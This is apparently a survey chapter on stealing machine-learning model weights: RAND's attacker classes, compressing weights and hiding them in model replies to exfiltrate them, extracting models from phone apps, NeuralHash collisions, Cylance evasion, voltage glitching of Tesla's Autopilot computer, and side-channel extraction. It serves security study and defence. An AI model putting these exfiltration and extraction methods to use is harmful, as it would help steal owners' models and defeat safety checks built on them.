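A watermark, a hidden identifying pattern in the weights, can help trace a stolen copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a language model, enough to record when and where that copy was stored. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.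 The owner also has to obtain the stolen copy to read the watermark, and an attacker who privately uses the copy to make adversarial examples has no reason to publish it.

### Compromised suppliers

A model server runs a lot of software that its owner did not write. Malicious code in any of it may be able to read what the server reads, including unencrypted weights, users' inputs and the threshold. RAND describes how attackers replaced a component of a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with one that extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. Attackers also exploited flaws in Ray, which many AI companies use to run their models. They compromised models, accessed sensitive data and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

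Other suppliers hold the data themselves, and they can be breached too. In July 2026 attackers breached Hugging Face, a widely used host of other developers' AI models. The evidence is then mostly in the supplier's logs, so the customer depends on the supplier to notice and report the breach. If the malicious code runs on the customer's own server instead, the best clue is a connection to an unfamiliar address.

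### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's report lists these routes among 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. RAND drew on published incidents and interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It included a route if it found evidence that it had been used, or if experts considered it likely or reported cases that were not public.

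RAND also defines five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), and five security levels (SL), each meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, a second proof of identity |
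| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| OC3: crime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access, software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
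| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, part of a processor meant to hide code and data from the rest of the machine.

The most important boundary for most companies is between SL2 and SL3. SL2 consists largely of good standard practice, and a company that meets it can reasonably expect to keep out most opportunistic hackers. But SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so one employee could still take the model. RAND says no organization can currently reach SL5, the highest level.

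The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If each person independently has a chance q of leaking the model in a year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The annual risk of a leak is then about 2% with 20 people and about 39% with 500. Software that lets people use the weights without copying them lowers each person's chance of causing a leak, so a company can reduce the risk without removing everyone's access.

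RAND wrote its framework for very large language models and assumed that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Many classifiers, however, are small enough to attach to an email. A company with a small model can still use the framework's attacker classes and most of its measures, but it should not rely on size for protection.

The follow-up report turns to secrets that are small by nature. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cover the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, including architectures and training methods. They list 44 routes, six of them specific to this kind of knowledge:

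- former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside
- surveillance from inside
- reading over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The 20 experts they consulted considered human sources the most serious threat. The experts also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a newer risk, which is that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show restricted information to staff who are not cleared to see it.

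The report sets five security levels for design knowledge, in addition to its levels for weights. A company can choose different levels for the two, for example SL4 for its weights and the second level for its design knowledge. It would then need to plan for adversarial examples from an attacker with grey-box access. Such an attacker could build a surrogate with the target's exact architecture, which makes adversarial examples transfer more often.

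### How long it takes to copy a model

A file's transfer time is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. At 100 megabits per second, a 20-megabyte classifier (160 million bits) takes 1.6 seconds to send, and a one-terabyte language model takes about 22 hours. Security staff have a fair chance of noticing a transfer that fills a connection for most of a day, but almost no chance of interrupting one that takes 1.6 seconds.

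If a thief can compress the terabyte 16-fold, the transfer takes about 1.4 hours. Brown and colleagues studied how far a thief could compress a model. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but those models must work immediately. A thief can compress further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later.

1. Divide the weights into small groups.
2. Replace each group with the closest entry in a short shared list, and store only the entry's number.
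3. Compress the remaining error in the same way, up to four times.
4. After the theft, rebuild the weights from the list and train the model further to restore its performance.

Brown and colleagues tested two versions of the public language model Qwen2, which normally uses 16 bits per weight. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
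|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper reports compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss. The 16-fold figure comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which is strictly a 14-fold reduction. The repair took one billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model had used. Random weights given the same training scored only 25.6%, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights.

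The larger model lost much more at similar compression, perhaps because it received only a twentieth of the repair training. The figures near 100 come from Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at a 160-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues did not fully test how well that model still worked, so the upper end of the range is a projection.

They also considered a thief who has broken into the server but cannot send a large file openly. The thief creates fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. The time in days is

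T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits sent to each user per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and under four days.

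The chance of avoiding detection for T days is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of being caught. With p at 0.1%, the text-only theft succeeds 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. These results depend on rough assumptions, such as p staying the same however much the thief sends. They also use 32-fold compression, which is more than the smaller Qwen2 model tolerated without a clear loss.

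A limit on outgoing data is therefore most useful for large models. It does little to protect a small classifier, because a service that sends a million one-kilobyte replies a day sends about a gigabyte, and a 20-megabyte model is 2% of that. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work without hurting customers.

Compression matters less for adversarial examples than for language models, because many of the classifiers under attack are already small. A compressed and repaired copy also has slightly different weights from the original, so for someone making adversarial examples it is only a very close surrogate. Brown and colleagues did not measure how well adversarial examples made on such a copy would transfer to the original.

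### How often models leak

Public records show that models leak, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many models companies try to keep secret, and nobody publishes that number. The count of leaks is also incomplete, because a case becomes public only if the thief posts the model, or if the owner notices the theft and then reports it or goes to court. An attacker who wants to keep fooling a fraud filter is better off keeping the theft secret.

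RAND expects public cases to understate the threat from states in particular. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites a collection of records on more than 20,000 US data breaches, over 11% of which involved accidental disclosure by the organization itself, but it does not show how many of the breaches exposed a model.

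None of the other evidence shows how often attackers obtain a model's weights. The ATLAS exercises show that testers with internal access can produce working attacks, but the testers chose their targets. Trend Micro counted exposed models, and RAND's feasibility scores are expert judgements about whether a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. A company can better estimate its own risk by counting the copies of its model and the people and suppliers with access to it.

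## How models are recovered from phone and computer software

A company that puts a model inside an app gives a copy of the model to everyone who installs the app. It may do this so that the app works offline, responds faster and keeps the user's photos on the phone. But an attacker can install the app too, and normally gets the same weights as every other user.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in their review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), consider it realistic that an attacker controls the phone. Such an attacker can analyse the files on it and watch the app run. Reading a model out of another person's phone while they use it is much harder, but an attacker rarely needs to.

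### From the package and from memory

An app arrives as a package, a compressed archive of code, images and other files, and the model is usually one of those files. Most developers run their models with a framework, ready-made software such as Google's TensorFlow Lite, and each framework stores models in its own format. The model file is easy to find because it often has a recognizable extension or contains the names of common network layers. Unless the developer has encrypted it, the file contains the architecture and weights in a documented format.

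Encryption makes the model file in the app package unreadable. But an ordinary framework cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into the phone's working memory before it can use the model. An attacker who controls the phone can watch that memory with debugging tools. They have to make the app use the model, then work out which part of the memory holds it. Encrypting the file several times does not prevent this, because the framework still needs a readable version.

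Some apps leave the model out of the package and download it after installation. This hides the model from someone who only unpacks the app, but the model still ends up on the phone.

A model recovered by either route may not be usable immediately. Phone formats are usually designed for running a model, not training it, so computing gradients takes further work. The attacker also has to know what input the model takes and what its outputs mean. This is easy to work out for a face detector that takes a photograph, but harder for a model that takes a list of a thousand unlabelled numbers.

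### How many apps left their models unprotected

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, made the best-known measurement. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and wrote a program to search them for frameworks and model files. To decide whether a file was encrypted, the program calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. A byte has 256 possible values. If all of them are equally common, as in well-encrypted data, H is 8. If only 16 of them occur, equally often, H is 4. Unencrypted models typically measured between 3.5 and 7.5. The team counted a file as encrypted if it measured at least 7.99 and was not simply compressed.

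A search of phone apps found 1,468 with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone could get them by downloading and unpacking the app. In a check, the search program missed 30 of 219 apps that used machine learning. Another 109 apps contained a machine-learning framework but no model, which suggests that they downloaded one later.

The 41% also depends on the mix of stores. One Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, and 34% of its apps left their models unencrypted, compared with 74% of those on Google Play.

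Many of the models had security uses. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. More than 100 banking and loan apps ran models on the phone, and the loan apps used face recognition to verify applicants. The team also looked at 1,341 apps that used cloud models from Google, Amazon or Baidu, and found no security-critical uses among them. Developers were therefore putting the models that would most interest an impostor on phones, where the impostor could study them.

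Huang and colleagues point out that attackers of phone apps often cannot control the model's input, because the user normally chooses it. Identity checks are an exception, because the impostor is the user and holds the camera. Sun and colleagues argue that a leaked model would make such checks easier to fool, but they did not test this with adversarial examples.

### Recovering encrypted models

The team then tried to recover encrypted models from memory. They picked 82 apps and allowed two hours for each. They got the model to run in only 29 of them, because some apps would not install and others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered 18 models from those 29 apps. The paper reports a 66% success rate, although 18 out of 29 is 62%.

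This rate applies only to apps that the team could operate. The sample was also not random, since the team chose many of the Chinese apps because their models were popular. However, the team deliberately kept its method simple, and a local criminal with a bank account would have avoided one of the main obstacles the team faced. Some of the easiest apps, such as camera apps that load their models immediately, took less than an hour.

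The paper describes 15 of the recovered models in detail. The team captured 12 of them just before the app released the memory it had used. Those apps had not erased the readable weights first, which gave an attacker more time to find them.

Three developers had taken extra precautions, and the team recovered their models anyway:

- A loan app encrypted its models one by one, put them in an archive and encrypted the archive. The readable models still appeared in memory.
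- An app that reads text from images encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The standard method failed, but the team found the weights by searching a copy of the app's memory.
- A malware detector left its model readable and instead encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model used as input. The team recovered the list when the app decrypted it.

The malware detector's developer had encrypted the list describing the model's input format, because a model is of little use to someone who doesn't know that format. But the app couldn't run the model without both the list and the weights, so it had to decrypt the list on the phone.

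Sun and colleagues told 12 large companies about the leaks, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, started work on stronger protection.

### One model in many apps

App developers often buy a model from a specialist company instead of training one. The same file then appears in many apps, so an attacker who recovers it from one app has the model used in all of them. Sun and colleagues recovered 18 models and, by matching files rather than attacking each app, found them in 347 apps, about 40% of all the apps with encrypted models. One liveness detector appeared in 81 apps, and one face detector in 77.

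Sharing a model among apps also gives an attacker more chances to obtain it, just as giving more employees access to the weights does. If each of 81 apps independently had a 5% chance of revealing the model to a particular attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95⁸¹, or about 98%.

The apps often use the seller's decryption software as well as its model. Strong software may protect the model in every app, but if it fails in one app, it will probably fail in the others. The model's security depends on software that the app's developer did not write and may not be able to inspect.

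If a bank and a photo app buy the same liveness detector, an attacker could extract the model from the photo app, however well the bank protects its own. An adversarial example that works on the shared model may then work in both apps, unless they preprocess images differently or use different thresholds.

Some copies may have been illegal. The team found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence for a model, including one licence shared by 12 companies. The sellers' software checked the licence before decrypting the model, but developers shipped the licence unprotected in the app. One seller charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, so competitors have a reason to copy a model even if they don't want to fool it.

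### Later counts

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, repeated the search on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 model files, but only about 3,000 different models. Of the files, 48.81% were unprotected, or 33.83% if each model is counted once. They report that the unprotected share rose over the period, despite greater awareness of the problem.

The two percentages imply that each unprotected model appeared in about eight copies on average, and each protected one in about four. Some of the most-copied files may be free public models that nobody needs to hide. If so, the lower percentage better reflects how often developers fail to protect their own models. The earlier 41% is a share of apps, so neither percentage is directly comparable with it.

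The same team also retested the recovery of encrypted models from memory. Only 27 of the encrypted models were in formats that the 2020 software could handle. The team tried 10 of them and this time recovered no complete, usable models. Some apps could not run with the monitoring software, some never used the model during the test, and some again required a foreign phone number or bank account. It was also hard to tell where a model began and ended in memory. Ruimin Sun worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure.

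The retest shows that software written for the frameworks of 2020 soon goes out of date. It is weaker evidence of how well encryption works, because many of the obstacles had nothing to do with encryption. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish between gaining access to a model and recovering it. An attacker with the encrypted file on their own phone may still be unable to extract a complete, reusable model if the developer used an unusual framework or encryption method.

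*DEMISTIFY* (Ren and Zuo, 2024) achieved a much higher success rate by using each app's own code to run its model. That code handles decryption and input preparation, so the attacker doesn't have to understand either. The software finds the model in an app, identifies the parts of the code needed to run it, and generates scripts that run those parts on demand. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 top Google Play apps (82.73%).

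An attacker who runs a model in this way can send it unlimited queries that the developer cannot see. Even if encryption keeps the weights secret, the attacker may therefore have much better black-box access than an online service would allow.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 41% left them unencrypted |
| Sun and colleagues | 29 apps with encrypted models that the team could run | Recovered the model from 18 |
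| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 model files, 3,000 of them different | 48.81% of files and 33.83% of different models unprotected |
| Nayan and colleagues | 10 encrypted models | Recovered none complete |
| Ren and Zuo | 1,511 top Google Play apps with models | Ran the model on demand in 82.73% |

All of these figures are at least two years old, and the 41% is at least six. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published up to December 2025, and the newest app-store count it lists is from 2024. Phones have since begun to run generative models such as the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4, which the older counts could not include. A developer will learn more about how exposed a particular app is by having someone try to extract its model than from any of these averages.

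### iPhone apps and their Android versions

Apple's system is more closed than Android, and researchers have studied it less. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. The collection included 2,312 top-rated free apps, of which 190 (about 8%) contained models. The team chose the other 595 apps because they seemed likely to contain models. The models averaged only 0.45 megabytes.

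The most common format was Apple's Core ML. Hu and colleagues call Core ML models grey boxes because outsiders can read their structure but have difficulty extracting their weights. Many companies also publish their iPhone apps for Android, so the team compared the two versions. They found 332 models in iPhone apps with the same structure and weights as models in the Android versions. Of these, 62 were in Core ML format on the iPhone but on Android used TensorFlow Lite, a format whose weights are easier to read.

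An attacker could therefore get the weights of those 62 models from Android without breaking any of Apple's protections. They make up roughly one in ten of the 638 Core ML models the team identified. The team also used what it had learned from comparing the two platforms to develop an attack for grey-box Core ML models, which had an average success rate of 75% on ten models.

Most apps did not have this weakness. In 125 of the 334 pairs, the Android app used completely different models, and in another 68 it had none on the device. In a closer study of 226 iPhone models, the team found that on Android, developers had moved the same function to a cloud service in 34 cases and had obfuscated or encrypted the model in 24.

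### NeuralHash

The best-known recovery of a model from a phone is that of Apple's NeuralHash, which people extracted before Apple had switched on the feature it was meant for. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. NeuralHash would run on the phone and reduce each photo to a short code, or hash. The system would compare this hash with those of known abuse images, which child-protection organizations would supply.

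An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works:

1. Scale the image to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. Use a neural network with 1.8 million weights to turn the image into 128 numbers that describe its content.
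3. Multiply these by a fixed table of numbers to get 96 new values.
4. Write 1 for each positive value and 0 for each of the others, which gives a 96-bit hash.

Two different images with the same hash are called a collision. An image deliberately altered to cause a collision is an adversarial example whose wrong output is a hash instead of a label.

On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had found NeuralHash in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, and had rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), another user produced a collision the same day. Ygvar warned that the rebuilt model's hashes could differ from an iPhone's by a few bits, because rounding errors build up differently on different hardware.

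Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud. It also said that nothing would happen to an account until it had 30 matches. A second, secret hashing algorithm on Apple's servers would then check the matching images, and people would review those that passed. According to Apple's documentation, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, the company chose the second hash to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash.

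Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected that if this version had collisions, the final version would too. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, thought an attacker could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images.

In Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Eric Rescorla argued that the discovery changed little. He distinguished evasion attacks, in which someone alters an abuse image so that its hash no longer matches, from forgery attacks, in which someone gives a harmless image the hash of an abuse image and sends it to an innocent person.

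Rescorla saw no clear defence against evasion other than keeping NeuralHash secret. Apple could hardly do that, because it had invited researchers to verify the code on their phones. But evasion was already easy, since users could turn off photo uploads to iCloud. Evaders may not have needed the model either. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported early tests in which cropping or rotating a picture changed its hash. With the model, however, they could check that the change had worked before uploading the picture.

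A forger would also need a hash from Apple's list. Apple kept the list secret, though anyone who had one of the listed images could now compute its hash. The forged images would then have to pass the second hash and the human reviewers. Rescorla was not sure how much the second hash would help. If it resembled NeuralHash, an image made to fool one might fool the other. The forger could then use the model on the phone as a surrogate for the one on the server, though nobody outside Apple could measure how well such images would transfer.

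Rescorla's conclusion is reasonable for a system where a server runs a secret check and people make the final decision. It would not apply to an app where the model on the phone decides alone.

### Later tests of NeuralHash

Struppek and colleagues took NeuralHash from a Mac and tested how easily they could force collisions. As a stand-in for the secret list, they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs. For each of 10,000 other images, they picked the dog hash that was already closest and altered the image to reduce

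L = (1/96) Σ max(0, −yᵢtᵢ)

where yᵢ is one of the 96 values from step 3 and tᵢ is +1 if the target hash has a 1 in that position and −1 if it has a 0. A value with the correct sign adds nothing to L, and one with the wrong sign adds more the further it is from zero. A second term kept the image similar to the original. Because the team had the weights, they could use gradients to find the right changes.

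The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the images, after an average of 1,190 steps. If hashes were evenly spread, finding an image with one particular 96-bit hash by trial and error would take about 8 × 10²⁸ attempts. The changes to the images were fairly large. The most-altered pixel value in each image moved by an average of about 40 of 255 brightness levels, and some images had visible patches of colour. The team tested only NeuralHash, without Apple's second hash or its reviewers.

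In their 2026 paper *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for collisions between unaltered images. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and ran it on photographs of celebrities' faces. If NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes were evenly distributed, the first collision should appear after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. They found several after about 2¹⁶ (65,536). For faces, NeuralHash therefore produced collisions about as often as an ideal 32-bit hash. It also often gave different hashes to images that people would consider the same.

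This work used only a copy that the researchers could run as often as they liked, without gradients. They describe it as the first demonstration of exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. However, *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) cites the company Roboflow's 2021 report of natural collisions in ImageNet. The 2026 paper adds evidence of how common they are among faces.

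Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that large-scale use would inevitably lead to many false matches. Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure was for accounts with at least 30 matches, so occasional collisions between faces do not refute it on their own. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

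By then Apple had dropped the scanning plan. In a 2023 letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023), it wrote that it could not carry out the plan without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users". But according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple has not disclosed what the model now does. Anyone who copied it in 2021 would still have it even if Apple deleted it from every phone.

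### Antivirus software on desktop computers

Desktop programs have the same weakness. An antivirus program has to check files even when the computer is offline, so companies that use a model for this often install it on their customers' machines.

In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber analysed an antivirus product made by Cylance, which scored files with a trained model instead of checking them against a list of known malware. By studying the software on their own computers, the researchers learned which features of a file affected its score, and found that the product gave much better scores to files resembling a popular video game. When they added text from the game to malicious programs, the product rated many of them as safe, though they still worked. Cylance disputed that the method worked on all malware, but changed its product.

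The researchers did not need gradients for this. They also did not have to stay within a perturbation budget, because a malicious program can carry a lot of text that it never uses.

Their access to the whole product, not just the model, mattered. The surrounding software turns each file into a list of features and processes the model's score afterwards, including applying any exceptions the company has added to avoid blocking popular programs. An attacker with a copy can look for mistakes in all of these steps, and can test each altered file on an offline computer before sending it to a victim.

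## How models are recovered from cars, chips and other hardware

A model in a car or smart camera can be much harder to extract than one in a phone app, because the maker may encrypt the device's storage, block debugging tools and allow only approved software to run. But an attacker can still buy the device and take it apart. They can disrupt the chip to cause an error they can exploit (fault injection), or measure the chip while it runs the model to work out what it is computing (a side-channel attack).

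Fault injection can give an attacker control of the whole device, which may let them obtain the exact weights. Side-channel attacks have recovered nearly complete architectures, but only small numbers of weights.

### How a voltage drop defeats a security check

A locked-down device checks its software each time it starts. Code fixed permanently in the chip verifies the digital signature of the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The first check relies on a certificate, whose short fingerprint the chip compares with one stored in its hardware. If an attacker replaces the certificate with their own, the fingerprints don't match and the device won't start.

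The comparison is only a few processor instructions. A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages, and if the voltage briefly drops below that range, the processor may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. A drop at the right moment can make the chip accept a certificate that it should have rejected. A drop that is too short has no effect, and one that is too long restarts the chip. After one success, the chip trusts the attacker's certificate, so the later checks also accept the attacker's software.

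The attacker doesn't need a high success rate, because a failed attempt only requires a restart. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe an attack on Hardware 4, the version of Tesla's Autopilot computer introduced in 2023. In tests on a single chip, they succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, a success took about six seconds on average once their equipment was working.

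### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin presented their first attack on the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the talk's announcement, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained root privileges, which means full control of the operating system, and could extract any code and user data. They also extracted a key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They said the computer's security was meant to protect Autopilot's models, but they don't mention extracting a model in the announcement.

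The later talk on Hardware 4 gives more detail about the models. The attack was mostly the same as on the previous version. The team had to remove more components from the circuit board, but they found no new protection against the attack.

Hardware 4 downloads encrypted weights from Tesla, together with an encrypted key that unlocks them. It decrypts the weights only inside its neural-network processor's secure memory. But the key appears in readable form in another processor's memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among what an attacker can extract. The chip's root keys, which never enter ordinary memory, seem safe. Encrypted models on phones have a similar weakness, except that the decrypted model itself appears in memory.

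An attacker with both the key and the encrypted files could in principle decrypt the weights on another computer and gain white-box access. The team considers Tesla's weights especially at risk and says outsiders could now investigate adversarial attacks, among other things. Their slides demonstrate access that could lead to the weights, but they don't show a decrypted model.

Earlier Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system used an Nvidia chip that was also vulnerable. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used a voltage drop to re-enable a hidden start-up program that the manufacturer had kept for testing. This gave them the highest privileges on the chip and let them extract firmware and decryption keys. The team noted that such attacks had been known since the early 2000s, yet manufacturers still seemed to forget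 to protect against them.

### From control of the car to adversarial examples

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, gained root access to the Autopilot computer in a Model S through a software flaw that Tesla later fixed. The firmware was not encrypted, so the researchers could study how the car processed its camera images.

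The team looked first at Tesla's automatic wipers. A neural network takes an image from a windscreen camera and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass is to be wet. The team could see the network's structure, but Tesla had converted its calculations to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers into a private format, so they treated the network as a black box and sent it altered images on the car itself. They had grey-box access with private queries, even though they controlled the computer running the model.

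Each query took at least a second, which ruled out the slower attacks. With two queries per pixel, a full gradient estimate for a camera image of 1,280 by 960 pixels would need about 2.5 million queries, which would take at least 28 days. The team instead started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards its own best version so far and the best version among all 50. This raised the score of one dry image from 0.01 to 0.82, with a change that people could hardly see.

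Nobody can alter individual pixels on a real windscreen, so the team next put a screen in the camera's view and searched for images that worked when displayed there. One had the same effect as sprinkling water on the glass.

To make the car miss a real lane marking, the team needed patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and they concluded that the lane-detection system was robust against this. But a few small stickers at an intersection made the car detect a lane that was not there, and Autosteer followed it towards the oncoming lane. The team needed root access to develop the wiper and sticker attacks, but not to carry them out on a target car.

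Tesla called the adversarial attack unrealistic "given that a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time", according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. In that reply, Tesla did not dispute that the stickers worked, and its objection would not apply to a car without an attentive driver.

### How a trace reveals the architecture

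An attacker who cannot take control of a device may still be able to measure it. Each layer of a network performs a certain number of calculations and reads a certain amount of data, and this affects the chip in measurable ways. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe several kinds of leakage:

- **Timing:** larger layers usually take longer, and different types of layer take different amounts of time.
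- **Power:** the chip's power use rises and falls as it moves from one operation to the next.
- **Electromagnetic signals:** switching circuits emit weak radio signals, which a probe near the chip can pick up.
- **Memory access:** the pattern of reads and writes can reveal a network's structure even if the model is encrypted.
- **Shared hardware:** on a cloud server, another customer's program can detect which data the model has recently used, or how long the processor takes to switch between programs.

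The last kind does not require physical access, so it can also affect models that never leave a data centre.

A convolutional layer shows how a trace can reveal a layer's size. Such a layer moves a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and multiplies at every position. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, give the number of multiplications as

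M = k_h × k_w × [(i_w − k_w + 1) / s] × [(i_h − k_h + 1) / s]

where k_h and k_w are the kernel's height and width, i_h and i_w are those of the image, and s is how far the kernel moves each time. For a 224 by 224 image and s = 1, a 3 by 3 kernel needs 443,556 multiplications and a 5 by 5 kernel needs 1,210,000. The second should take about 2.7 times as long on a chip that does them at a constant rate.

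Other kernels are harder to tell apart. A 1 by 4 kernel and a 2 by 2 kernel need almost the same number of multiplications, but Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found a slight timing difference between their traces. They could even distinguish a 3 by 4 kernel from a 4 by 3 one, though both need the same number of multiplications. Most earlier methods made no such distinctions because they assumed that kernels were square and that the model followed a common design.

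Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices, without relying on a list of known models. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals while it ran the target model, then ran each of 5,530 possible first layers and kept the one whose signals matched best. With that layer fixed, they did the same for the second, and so on. Finding two layers this way takes 11,060 trials, compared with about 30.6 million for testing every combination.

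The method took about three hours per layer. The team tested it on 18 models with 28 to 242 layers, which took between three and a half and 30 days each. It recovered the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy on average and made no mistakes on 14 of the models. But 17 of the models had branches that later rejoined, and the method could not always tell which earlier layers fed into a join. The team assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly, so the 99.91% does not measure how well the method recovers the complete architecture from signals alone.

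In NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, co-author Aydin Aysu says the team could recreate the model or "a very close surrogate". The technique described in the paper recovers no weights, so it gives grey-box access. An attacker would still have to train the surrogate or find suitable weights elsewhere. Finding them may be easy if the developer started from a public pretrained model.

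### How a trace reveals a weight

To recover weights, an attacker has to learn the values of the numbers the chip is processing, not just how many there are. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. When the chip replaces the old total with the new one, some stored bits change, and more changes generally use more power. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how many bits should change, and compare the prediction with the power measurements.

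Suppose the running total is 4, or 0100 in binary, and the unknown weight is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The table shows how many bits would change for two inputs.

| Guessed weight | Input is 1 | Input is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

If one bit changes for the first input and two for the second, the weight must be 2. In a real chip, many other circuits switch at the same time and hide such small differences. The attacker therefore records many runs with different inputs and picks the weight whose predicted bit changes correlate best with the measurements. The predictions for the next weight depend on the new running total, so the attacker has to recover the weights in order.

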